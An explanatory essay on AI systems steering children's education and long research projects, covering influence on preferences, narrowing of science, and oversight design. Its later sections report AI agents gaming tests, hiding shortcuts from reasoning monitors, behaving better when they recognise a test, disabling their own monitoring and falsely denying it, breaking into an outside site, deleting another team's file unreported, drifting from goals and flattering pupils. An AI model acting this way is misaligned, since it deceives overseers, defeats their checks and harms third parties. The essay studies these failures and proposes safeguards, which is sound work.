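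A lottery of this size could miss a modest effect. The difference between two groups of 150 has a chance error of about 0.12 standard deviations. If earlier scores correlate with later ones at 0.8, adjusting for them reduces the error to about 0.07. Several campuses could also pool their lotteries.

The result would hold only for the kinds of families who apply. It would also measure the effect of the whole school, including its guides, rewards and classmates. More than 2,600 public-school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use Alpha's platform, according to company documents that the *New York Times* reviewed. A district could test the software itself by randomly assigning half of its classes to use it and the rest to have ordinary lessons, with the same rewards and adult support for both.

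## Could the AI change the child or the science that is supposed to judge it?

An AI that directs a child's education for ten years helps to form the adult who will later judge that education. If it steers the child towards programming, she may grow up to love it and be grateful for the choice. An AI that directs research can likewise influence which questions researchers find interesting and how young researchers learn to recognise good work. Their approval, like the grown child's, is weaker evidence that the AI chose well than it seems, because the AI helped to shape the standards they judge by. Researchers can look for such changes in millions of scientific papers, but they have much less evidence about children.

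### Preferences that an AI can influence

Most methods for making AI systems act as people want treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state" that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, a rule that scores the AI's actions. Those actions can change the person's state, so the same action can score badly before the change and well after it.

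Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man called Bob, who wants an AI system never to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob scores the first one −100 and each later one +100. If the system adds up his scores as they come in, it gets the highest total over three or more steps by converting him, and it can do this without intending any harm. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, because no course of action is best according to every version of Bob.

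They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize clicks over time work much like this. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to asking only the final Bob. A school that judged its software by an end-of-year survey of pupils would be doing the same.

### Three curricula for one child

Suppose an AI chooses one special subject for a girl and keeps to it for two periods, from age 10 to 13 and from 13 to 16. These are her ratings out of ten:

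| Subject | Her rating at 10 | Her rating at 13, after three years of it | Her rating at 13 if she had gone to an ordinary school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Programming | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Field biology | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The best subject depends on whose ratings the AI adds up over the two periods:

| Whose wishes count | Drawing | Programming | Field biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl at 10, for both periods | **16** | 6 | 12 |
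| The girl each subject produces, for both periods | 12 | **18** | 14 |
| The girl at 10, then the girl she would have become without the AI | 12 | 7 | **15** |

If the AI follows the child's present wishes, it should teach her drawing, although she will like it less by 13. If her later wishes count, it should teach programming, which she dislikes now but will come to love. Without the AI, she would have wanted to learn biology, but nobody can observe those wishes. A school could estimate them from similar children at schools that don't use the AI, as long as there are some.

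If each period is scored by how she feels at the time, the best choice depends on how many periods are counted. Over two periods, drawing scores 8 + 6 = 14, ahead of biology with 13 and programming with 12. But if her ratings stay the same for a third period, programming leads with 21, and the other two score 20. An AI that plans further ahead has more reason to change her, because it has longer to benefit from the change. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases. They also show that planning only a short way ahead can do harm, for example when a system offers clickbait because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose.

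They compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. Some reward the AI for unwanted influence, and others forbid almost everything it could do. The most cautious one allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having no AI. If every version of the girl gives ordinary schooling a 5, biology is acceptable to all three versions in the table. But the keen programmer she might have become also counts, and if that version gives biology a 4, the AI may not teach it.

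The objectives fail in simple made-up examples, but they may not fail as badly in practice. Carroll and colleagues note that people often help each other acceptably without a complete theory of how to weigh someone's past and future wishes. A good school also changes some of what children want, and Carroll and colleagues accept that influence can be the whole point of an educational assistant.

### A right to an open future

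The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a limit on such influence in 1980. *The child's right to an open future* (Darby, 2013) explains Feinberg's view that children have "rights in trust", which they can't exercise until they are adults. For example, an adult can choose an occupation or a religion, so nobody should close off those choices during her childhood.

*A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats the American case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* as a test of this right. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court had considered the parents' religious freedom without finding out what all the children wanted. A 15-year-old who leaves school to learn farming may be content at 30, but her upbringing helped to make her content.

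Feinberg saw that asking the adult whether she approves of her upbringing would be circular. He suggested starting from the child's own inclinations and strengthening them. This would favour drawing in the example, provided her love of drawing is really hers, but by ten it may owe a lot to a parent who draws.

Counting options is difficult too. Amish communities offer ways of life that the wider society doesn't, so a rule that favours the largest number of options isn't neutral between the two. Some options are also available only to those who start early. Professional violinists usually have to start as young children, and the hours of practice leave less time for everything else.

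The principle therefore works better as a minimum than as a target. It gives a clear reason to object if software puts an eleven-year-old on a mathematics course that rules out engineering, but it doesn't help anyone choose between three subjects that all leave engineering open.

### Choices that change the chooser

People often make big decisions by imagining how each option would feel. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this fails when an experience is unlike anything the person has known and also changes what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. Someone without children can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change her values. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become.

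That answer is harder to apply to a ten-year-old when someone else makes the choice. Her parents might want to discover who she becomes after six years of programming, but she has to live as that person.

Richard Pettigrew replies in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that ordinary decision theory can handle these choices. A person who doesn't know how much she will value an outcome can assign probabilities to the possible values, just as she does with uncertain facts. If her values will change, she can take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves want. In the example, if the girl at 10 has weight w and the girl each subject produces has weight 1 − w, the value of a subject is

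w × (rating at 10) + (1 − w) × (rating at 13)

Drawing comes to 6 + 2w, programming to 9 − 6w and biology to 7 − w. Drawing is best if w is above 0.375, programming is best if w is below 0.375, and biology is never best.

Pettigrew's method makes the disagreement precise, but somebody still has to set the weight w, and Pettigrew leaves considerable freedom in choosing it. A parent who thinks childhood matters for its own sake will choose a high w, and one who sees it mainly as preparation will choose a low one. If an AI sets w without telling anyone, it has made one of the most important decisions in the girl's education. The method also assumes that an 8 from the girl at 10 means the same as an 8 from her at 13.

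### Parents and teachers shape children too

An obvious objection is that every upbringing does this, so influence alone can't be wrong. Parents take children to church or to football and are pleased when the children grow up to like it. A good literature teacher changes what pupils enjoy.

The objection is right about influence in general, but it also counts in favour of AI in some families. A child whose parents know only one way of life might first hear about marine biology or the law from an AI tutor, which could keep open a future that her parents would have ruled out.

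Most children have several influences that disagree with one another. A girl with a strict father may have an easygoing aunt, a teacher with different politics and friends who disagree with all of them. She can compare these people and argue with them. If one AI chose her lessons, answered her questions and assessed her progress for ten years, she would hear fewer independent opinions about its choices. Copies of the same system might also be influencing her friends in the same direction.

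A school can also train or adjust software to raise a measure such as pupils' satisfaction, and repeat this across thousands of children. Parents want their children's approval too, but they can't test and adjust their methods on that scale. The objection is therefore strongest when the AI is one influence among many and other people judge the results, and much weaker when the AI is with the child for most of the day and the school judges the AI by what she says she likes.

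### What may change in a child besides marks

Many teenagers already talk to AI as they might to a friend. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). Of these, 72 per cent had tried an AI companion, and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users had discussed something important with an AI instead of a person. A similar share found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends, but 80 per cent of users spent more time with friends than with AI companions. A survey like this can't show whether AI companions cause loneliness or attract teenagers who are already lonely.

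A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in 2025 came closer to testing cause and effect, but with adults. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of text or voice conversation with ChatGPT. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. But participants chose how much to use it, so that result is only a correlation.

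Some experiments suggest that AI can reduce motivation. Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 adults, who did one task with or without generative AI and then another task alone. After working with AI, people found the next task more boring and felt less motivated by it. Pupils in Turkey also became less motivated when their teachers had an AI assistant. Neither result shows whether the effect lasts for years or grows.

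Rewards can change what a child enjoys, even without AI. In a 1973 experiment, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, those children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no reward. Psychologists still dispute how widely this applies, and rewards do less harm when a child already dislikes the task. But software that offers prizes because they raise this month's marks could reduce a child's interest in a subject she already liked, and the marks would not show it.

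The effects of AI teaching on persistence and friendship over a whole childhood are still conjecture. A child who always gets a hint within ten seconds may never learn to stay with a hard problem for an hour, but software could also make her try for longer than a busy teacher would. She may miss out on friendships if she studies alone with an AI, or have more time for friends if she finishes by noon. To find out, a school would have to measure persistence and friendship separately from marks.

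### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

The largest study of AI and research topics is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a language model to find papers whose titles and abstracts indicated that the scientists had used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Most of these used older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that classify images.

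Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, and the others took 8.7. The advantages in output and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but ambitious people may have been quicker to adopt AI.

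To measure how widely the papers ranged, they turned each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of n papers at points p₁ to pₙ, with c as their average position, the "knowledge extent" is the distance from c to the farthest paper:

maximum of ‖pᵢ − c‖

The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", meaning that many scientists work on the same popular topic but take little notice of one another.

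The 4.63 per cent is a difference between two groups of papers. It doesn't mean that science as a whole shrank by that much, which would be surprising because AI papers were under 1 per cent of the total. The study also can't establish that AI caused the difference. The best clue to a cause is that scientists used AI most on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and funding mattered little.

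A tool that supplies missing data can have the opposite effect. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, provided structures for many proteins whose structure was unknown. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They have found no such shift in early drug development so far.

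The two findings are consistent if scientists move to topics where data are plentiful. An AI in charge of a battery laboratory may prefer familiar materials because it can predict their behaviour more accurately, and each experiment strengthens that preference. After ten years, the experts reviewing the programme may have spent their careers on those materials too. Nobody has observed a whole field narrow this way under AI direction, and the AI could avoid it by running experiments where data are scarce.

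### Choosing problems to fit the tool

In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes how he began deliberately choosing problems that suited Claude. He had earlier guided the model through a theoretical calculation in two weeks and found the work exhausting. Claude can draw on many fields, writes code fluently and reads quickly, so he looked for calculations that researchers in one field had been unable to do but researchers in another knew how to do.

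Physicists, for example, have developed exact methods for Feynman integrals, which they use to predict what happens when particles collide. Biologists and statisticians who compare models need integrals of the same mathematical form, but usually estimate them by random sampling. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) presents a toolkit that lets a language model apply the physicists' methods to these other problems. Claude plans the calculation and writes any missing code, while conventional programs compute every number. A person sets the targets and standards.

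According to DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), Schwartz and 19 collaborators started with about 400 candidate problems and produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) reports that all 36 are still being explored and verified.

Claude was less good at recognising which results mattered. One project used an equation from 2005 that tests whether chance alone can explain the mix of tree species in a forest. Ecologists had not been able to compute it at scale, but Claude did so for a forest in Panama and found that the mix changes 4.5 times faster than chance allows. Schwartz took the result to the ecologist James O'Dwyer, who admired the calculation but expected it to "be met with a shrug by many ecologists", because they already knew that chance alone could not explain the mix. O'Dwyer suggested subtracting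 the effect of chance and studying what remained, such as competition between species.

DeepTech reports a similar case in genetics. Claude solved an integral from 1992 about rare mutations, but the Harvard biologist Michael Desai thought the question had limited value and proposed studying pairs of neighbouring mutations. Claude then analysed 5.7 billion pairs from 113 people in the Gambia. Gene conversion, in which one chromosome copies a short stretch of DNA from its partner, could explain about 95 per cent of the departures from the standard model.

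In these projects, the expert's main contribution was a better question. Zinner reports that this happened in almost every project outside physics, and that Claude preferred old, highly cited debates. Looking at such debates is a sensible way for an outsider to find important problems, but it leads to questions the field has already discussed at length. If an AI had also made the final decision about what to pursue, the ecology project might have ended with the number 4.5.

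Work that suits an AI can still be valuable when people would never have got round to it. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78 per cent) of the articles or their appendices. One mismatched number is enough for a flag, so a flagged article's conclusions may still be right. In 496 cases, the model also made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.

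### Who will still be able to judge the work?

Schwartz had spent decades practising physics, so when Claude called one of its physics results fantastic, he could tell whether it was, and often it wasn't. In other fields he needed someone like O'Dwyer to judge Claude's work.

Young researchers may get less of that practice. Zinner reports that Claude took about twenty minutes to reproduce results from one of Schwartz's papers, for which he had spent weeks writing code, and that it also pointed out a better algorithm. Schwartz might once have given such work to a graduate student, and he writes that he still doesn't know how to train graduate students. AI can also do harder exercises. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of a set of unpublished physics problems that take leading physicists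 about a day each.

Research teams that use AI already include fewer junior scientists. Hao and colleagues counted an average of 1.99 on papers that used AI, 31 per cent fewer than the 2.89 on other papers. The number of established scientists was only 11 per cent lower. These figures mostly predate chatbots, and they don't measure skill. The junior scientists who used AI also led projects sooner, so they may have spent less time on routine work and more on decisions.

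There is more direct evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using an AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. A few months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use the AI, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth is also a simpler skill than choosing a research question. But these doctors had already learned the skill, and a student who has AI from the start may never learn it.

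Losing research judgement would take longer to notice. Suppose scientists lead laboratories for 25 years and the same number retire each year. Ten years after the first leaders without this practice take over, such leaders run 40 per cent of laboratories. Those running the other 60 per cent can still recognise a poor choice of question, so the field may seem healthy. After 25 years, all the leaders who learned the old way have retired.

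People may learn a different kind of judgement instead. Schwartz learned when to let Claude continue with a calculation and when to push it towards a better method. That skill might be enough to direct research well, or it might depend on the physics he already knew. A university could find out by randomly choosing some students to write down their own next experiment, and their reasons, before they see the AI's suggestion. It could later ask these students and the others to pick promising projects without AI, then wait a few years to see which projects succeeded.

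## Could the AI pursue something other than what it was asked, and would anyone notice?

An AI in charge could pursue something other than what it was asked to do, and people might not notice for years. Agents sometimes chase a high score or remove a safeguard that is in their way, and their explanations don't always mention it. There is much less evidence that today's agents keep hidden aims of their own over a long project. Supervisors may struggle to tell a mistake, a trick and a hidden aim apart, because all three can leave the same record.

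### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the agent in the battery laboratory tests 40 mixtures but leaves six out of its report, all of which failed early. It may have mistaken those results for faulty readings. That would be *honest incompetence*, in which the agent tries to follow its instructions and gets something wrong. It may have left them out to improve the average, which is gaming the measure. Or it may have an *aim at odds with its instructions*, where "aim" means only a consistent pattern in what the system does. For example, it may be protecting a family of materials that it has favoured since the first month, although the head of the laboratory told it to compare all families fairly.

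One report can't distinguish between these explanations, but it helps to ask what the agent would have done if the six mixtures had scored unusually well. A careless filter for odd readings would still have removed them, while an agent gaming the measure would have kept them. An agent that favoured one family would have kept or dropped them depending on their family, even if this lowered its score.

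| Failure | In a research log | In a pupil's lesson record | Why a long horizon hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest incompetence | The agent drops some good materials and keeps some bad ones | The software moves some children on too soon and holds others back | The real result arrives years later, when many other things could explain it |
| Gaming the measure | Exclusions and choices of test nearly always raise the reported capacity | Quizzes closely resemble the practice questions, so marks rise but work on paper doesn't improve | The measure keeps improving until somebody sees the target outcome |
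| An aim at odds with the instructions | Money keeps going to work that nobody requested, even when this lowers the score | Lessons keep running past the time the school set, with no benefit to marks | Each diversion is small, and the system may have no chance to act on the aim in the first year |

In practice, incompetence can make every error lean in the same direction if the agent has misunderstood something basic. An oversight can also look like a cover-up, as when the agent in Lee and colleagues' study checked its experiments against its own incomplete list.

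### How often agents cheat in tests

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming in the six-day research runs, which is evidence for incompetence. Google's latest results are also fairly reassuring. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to. In rare cases during training, it did try to game its grading.

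Other tests found much more cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of them would not admit it when the testers asked.

How often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks varies enormously between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures this across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives figures of 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a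 large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Even the lowest of these rates matters over several years. If a three-year project contains 200 situations as tempting as those in the test, and the agent cheats in each with a probability of 0.8 per cent, the chance that it cheats at least once is

1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

At a rate of 4.1 per cent, the AI would cheat about eight times. Nobody knows how many such situations a real project contains, and cheating once may do little damage.

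A low rate of misbehaviour can also mean that the model recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task on which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When an added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. These results come from a single task in an experiment that took a couple of days, and the post calls its findings very tentative.

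The same post also reports that automatic graders marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice suspected that the graders were wrong. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described, and the difference was large enough to change what the solution did.

### Why a clean explanation can mislead

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is one of the easiest ways to supervise them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes how training can make this reasoning less informative. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for gaming the training measure to the written reasoning.

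Words related to such shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

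If training penalizes a model when its reasoning reveals a shortcut, it rewards the model both for giving up the shortcut and for taking it without mentioning it in its reasoning.

We can estimate what a supervisor would notice by comparing 10,000 tasks at the start of such a run with another 10,000 at the end. We assume that the model takes 1,000 shortcuts in the first batch and 26 per cent more, or 1,260, in the second, in line with the rise in the signs Google measured.

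| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

A supervisor who counts the shortcuts the model mentions would see a 10 per cent improvement, even though the model is taking more shortcuts overall. Among tasks whose reasoning mentions no shortcut, the share that contain one would rise from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 20.

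The same thing could happen in a school if the supplier trains its software on teachers' ratings of its explanations. Teachers would give a low rating to "I moved her on because it raises the pass rate". The software might learn to stop moving children on too soon, or it might keep doing so and learn to write that the child has a secure grasp of fractions.

Reading a model's reasoning is still useful, since even at the end of Google's run the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but avoiding the penalty may not be enough. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when it was released, because the test did not exist yet.

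### Agents that overstep

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both cases arose during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rank them among its most severe.

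OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The cause was still unknown when Zorz (2026) reported the incident in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. Excessive persistence would be a form of incompetence, because an agent that treats every obstacle as part of the job has poor judgment. The false denial is more worrying, although an agent that has lost track of its earlier steps could also deny them by mistake. If OpenAI can't tell which kind of failure this was, even with full access to its agents' records, a head teacher is unlikely to be able to tell in a similar case.

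InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents were gaming the test, and their break-in harmed an outside company.

Ordinary users seem to notice overstepping more often than gaming. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 43.4 per cent of them as overeagerness and 6.0 per cent as reward hacking, the usual technical term for gaming the measure. Almost four in five caused negligible or minor harm, and 3.4 per cent caused severe harm. These shares are weak evidence of how common each failure is, because users can't report a trick that fooled them.

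### Drift during long tasks

An agent can also gradually drift from the goal it was given. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal at the start and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, but every model drifted to some degree. As the history grew longer, models became more likely to continue patterns in the text, and this tendency was correlated with drift.

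In a school, an AI could depart from its instructions without making any error that stands out. Suppose the software is told to give a pupil one hard problem every Friday. She is ill one Friday and tired the next, so she gets easy problems. After two months, most of the recent Fridays on record have easy problems, and the software continues the pattern.

An agent may also lose its instructions when it condenses its history. Suppose it summarises its notes once a week and each summary has a 98 per cent chance of preserving a particular instruction. After three years, or 156 summaries, the instruction has a 0.98¹⁵⁶, or about 4 per cent, chance of having survived. An agent that rereads the original instructions every week avoids this problem, but it may still give them less weight than its recent habits.

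### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Nobody can train a system on every situation it will meet in three years of research or ten years of schooling. A tutor that behaves well with fractions homework may later face a 14-year-old who asks it to keep something from her parents. Its response then depends on whether its *alignment training*, which is meant to make it act as people intend, still works in cases unlike those it was trained on.

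Some training improves an AI's behaviour in situations quite different from those it was trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but brought no improvement in separate audits.

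That last result is a warning for buyers of such systems, because the training that targets a safety test most directly can produce a good score and little else. Lindsey (December 2026) is more pessimistic overall, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that carry over well and one that doesn't.

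### A tutor trained to please

An AI tutor can depart from its instructions by being too agreeable. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found one cause in how people judge answers. They sometimes preferred a well-written answer that matched their own view to a correct one, and the models that developers train to predict people's preferences sometimes rated such answers higher too.

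*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured how a student's suggested answer affected five OpenAI models in a simulated classroom. When the student mentioned a wrong answer, the models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points, and when the student mentioned the right one, it rose by about as much. Smaller models were more easily swayed, which matters if a school chooses one to save money. The models tested are now old. Gray Swan gives a current model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a sycophancy score of 17.0 per cent, but that general test doesn't involve tutoring.

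People tend to like a flattering AI. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), adults discussed personal conflicts with an AI. Those who got a sycophantic one became surer they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, yet they rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. A school that judged its AI tutor by pupils' satisfaction could therefore end up choosing a more flattering one.

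No one has measured how years of this would affect a child. If she makes 20 mistakes a week that the tutor should point out, and the tutor lets one in ten pass to keep her happy, 80 go uncorrected in a 40-week school year and 800 in ten years. Later lessons would expose many of them, but her sense of how good her work is might be harder to repair. If the tutor has called all her essays "excellent" since she was eight, she may not hear otherwise until an examiner marks her work at 18.

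Encouragement can help, since a child who feels hopeless may stop trying, and a tutor can be warm and still mark accurately. Developers can correct flattery quickly once they notice it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. But millions of adults were using that model and many complained, while a nine-year-old is unlikely to complain that her tutor praises her slightly too much.

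### How serious do experts think this is?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the six-day research runs, take one of the calmer views. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI's wrong aims lead to disaster, as the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

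Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, is far more worried. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

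Much of the disagreement is about whether gaming stays a narrow problem. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, which supports Christiano's concern. But the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat least in Gray Swan's tests. This could be because developers are fixing the defect, or because the models have become better at recognising tests, in which case the low rates would be a poor guide to how they would behave in the third year of a project.

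## What oversight does a long AI-run research project need?

A long AI-run research project needs people who set its aims and limits, records that the agent can't change, and outside experts who can stop the work. Clinical trials offer a model, as some have had independent monitoring committees since the early 1960s. Experiments with AI agents suggest that fixed predictions and complete records help, but nobody has tested a full scheme over several years.

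### Six rules for a three-year project

In the battery laboratory, the scheme could work like this:

1. The head of the laboratory writes down the aim, the budget and the things the agent may not change, such as the storage test that decides which material is best.
2. Before each experiment, the agent records what it expects and what result would prove it wrong. The software then locks the entry.
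3. The laboratory keeps all code, raw data and logs, including those of failed experiments, where the agent can read them but not edit them.
4. Work stops at each *review gate*, a fixed point where outside experts must approve the next stage.
5. Before the project relies on an important result, another group repeats it with its own cells and its own analysis.
6. The head decides in advance what would end a line of work, and how long the agent must pursue it before giving up.

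The last rule includes a minimum effort because agents have abandoned hard questions with most of their time left.

Le Cong, an associate professor at Stanford University, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that people should set the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks and interpret the results, while the AI carries out the experiment. He suggests adding a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." That rule suits physical steps and spending, but applying it to every choice of analysis would give the project's head too many requests to handle.

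Agents can also easily ignore written instructions, as they did in the six-day research runs. The most important limits should therefore be built into the agent's permissions. For example, an agent with no access to the storage test can't make it easier.

### Predictions that nobody can rewrite

In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues at Caltech built a research loop around a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a room full of obstacles. Their earlier loop had drifted towards small refinements of its best design, much like the agent in the ten-week run.

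In the new loop, every experiment has a card. Before training starts, an agent writes on the card why the experiment is worth running, what result the agent predicts and what would count against the prediction. Nobody can change these entries once the experiment is running. Another agent checks the code against the card, and others later add the result and an explanation.

The researchers ran this loop twice over the same eleven lines of research. In one run, the agents consulted a store of one researcher's preferences about what makes a good experiment, drawn mostly from interviews. In the other, the agents had only the shared instructions.

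| | With the preferences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Completed experiments | 27 | 27 |
| Predictions that failed | 20 | 19 |
| Violations of the rules | 0 | 0 |
| Best score from training, out of 100 | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments on adapting the robot after training | 5 | 0 |

The many failed predictions are a good sign, because a system that reports only successes is probably making easy predictions or explaining away bad results. In one case a new design raised the score by 2.6 points, but the agent recorded a failure because the card had required 3.

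Failures also led to the best trained design. After two predictions failed, the agents examined the expert program the robot was copying and found that it had never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. They added sidestepping and braking to the examples and retrained the robot, which produced the score of 91.0.

The preferences changed what the agents explored, but neither run clearly scored higher overall. Agents with the preferences tried adapting the robot after training and passed lessons between lines of research. Without the preferences, agents on about seven lines of research separately discovered the same problem with the expert program before one of them acted on it. The preferences also led to some of the most expensive failures.

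Both runs used the cards, so comparing them tests the effect of the preferences, not the cards. The evidence that cards prevent drift comes from comparing these runs with the earlier loop, which also differed in other ways. A different researcher operated each run, and the shared instructions already reflected much of the first researcher's taste. All of the work was also done in simulation, where experiments are easy to repeat.

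The loop's stopping rules would be useful elsewhere. Each design got one training run, then two more unless the first had gone badly. The system skipped an experiment after five failed repairs to the experiment's own code, but computer breakdowns didn't count. If an agent suspected an error in the scoring program, the whole loop had to halt until a person dealt with it.

### What a finished paper leaves out

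*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that take research from an idea to a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both sometimes used a reduced or invented data set without disclosing it in the papers they produced. In four of 20 runs on deliberately mislabelled data, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy of 97 to 100 per cent, although the wrong labels should have limited a legitimate method to about 70 or 80 per cent.

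They then tested whether an AI auditor could find four kinds of flaw: choosing unsuitable tests, training on the test data, misusing measures of success, and reporting only the best of many results. For each flaw, the auditor judged 200 cases, half of which contained it.

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
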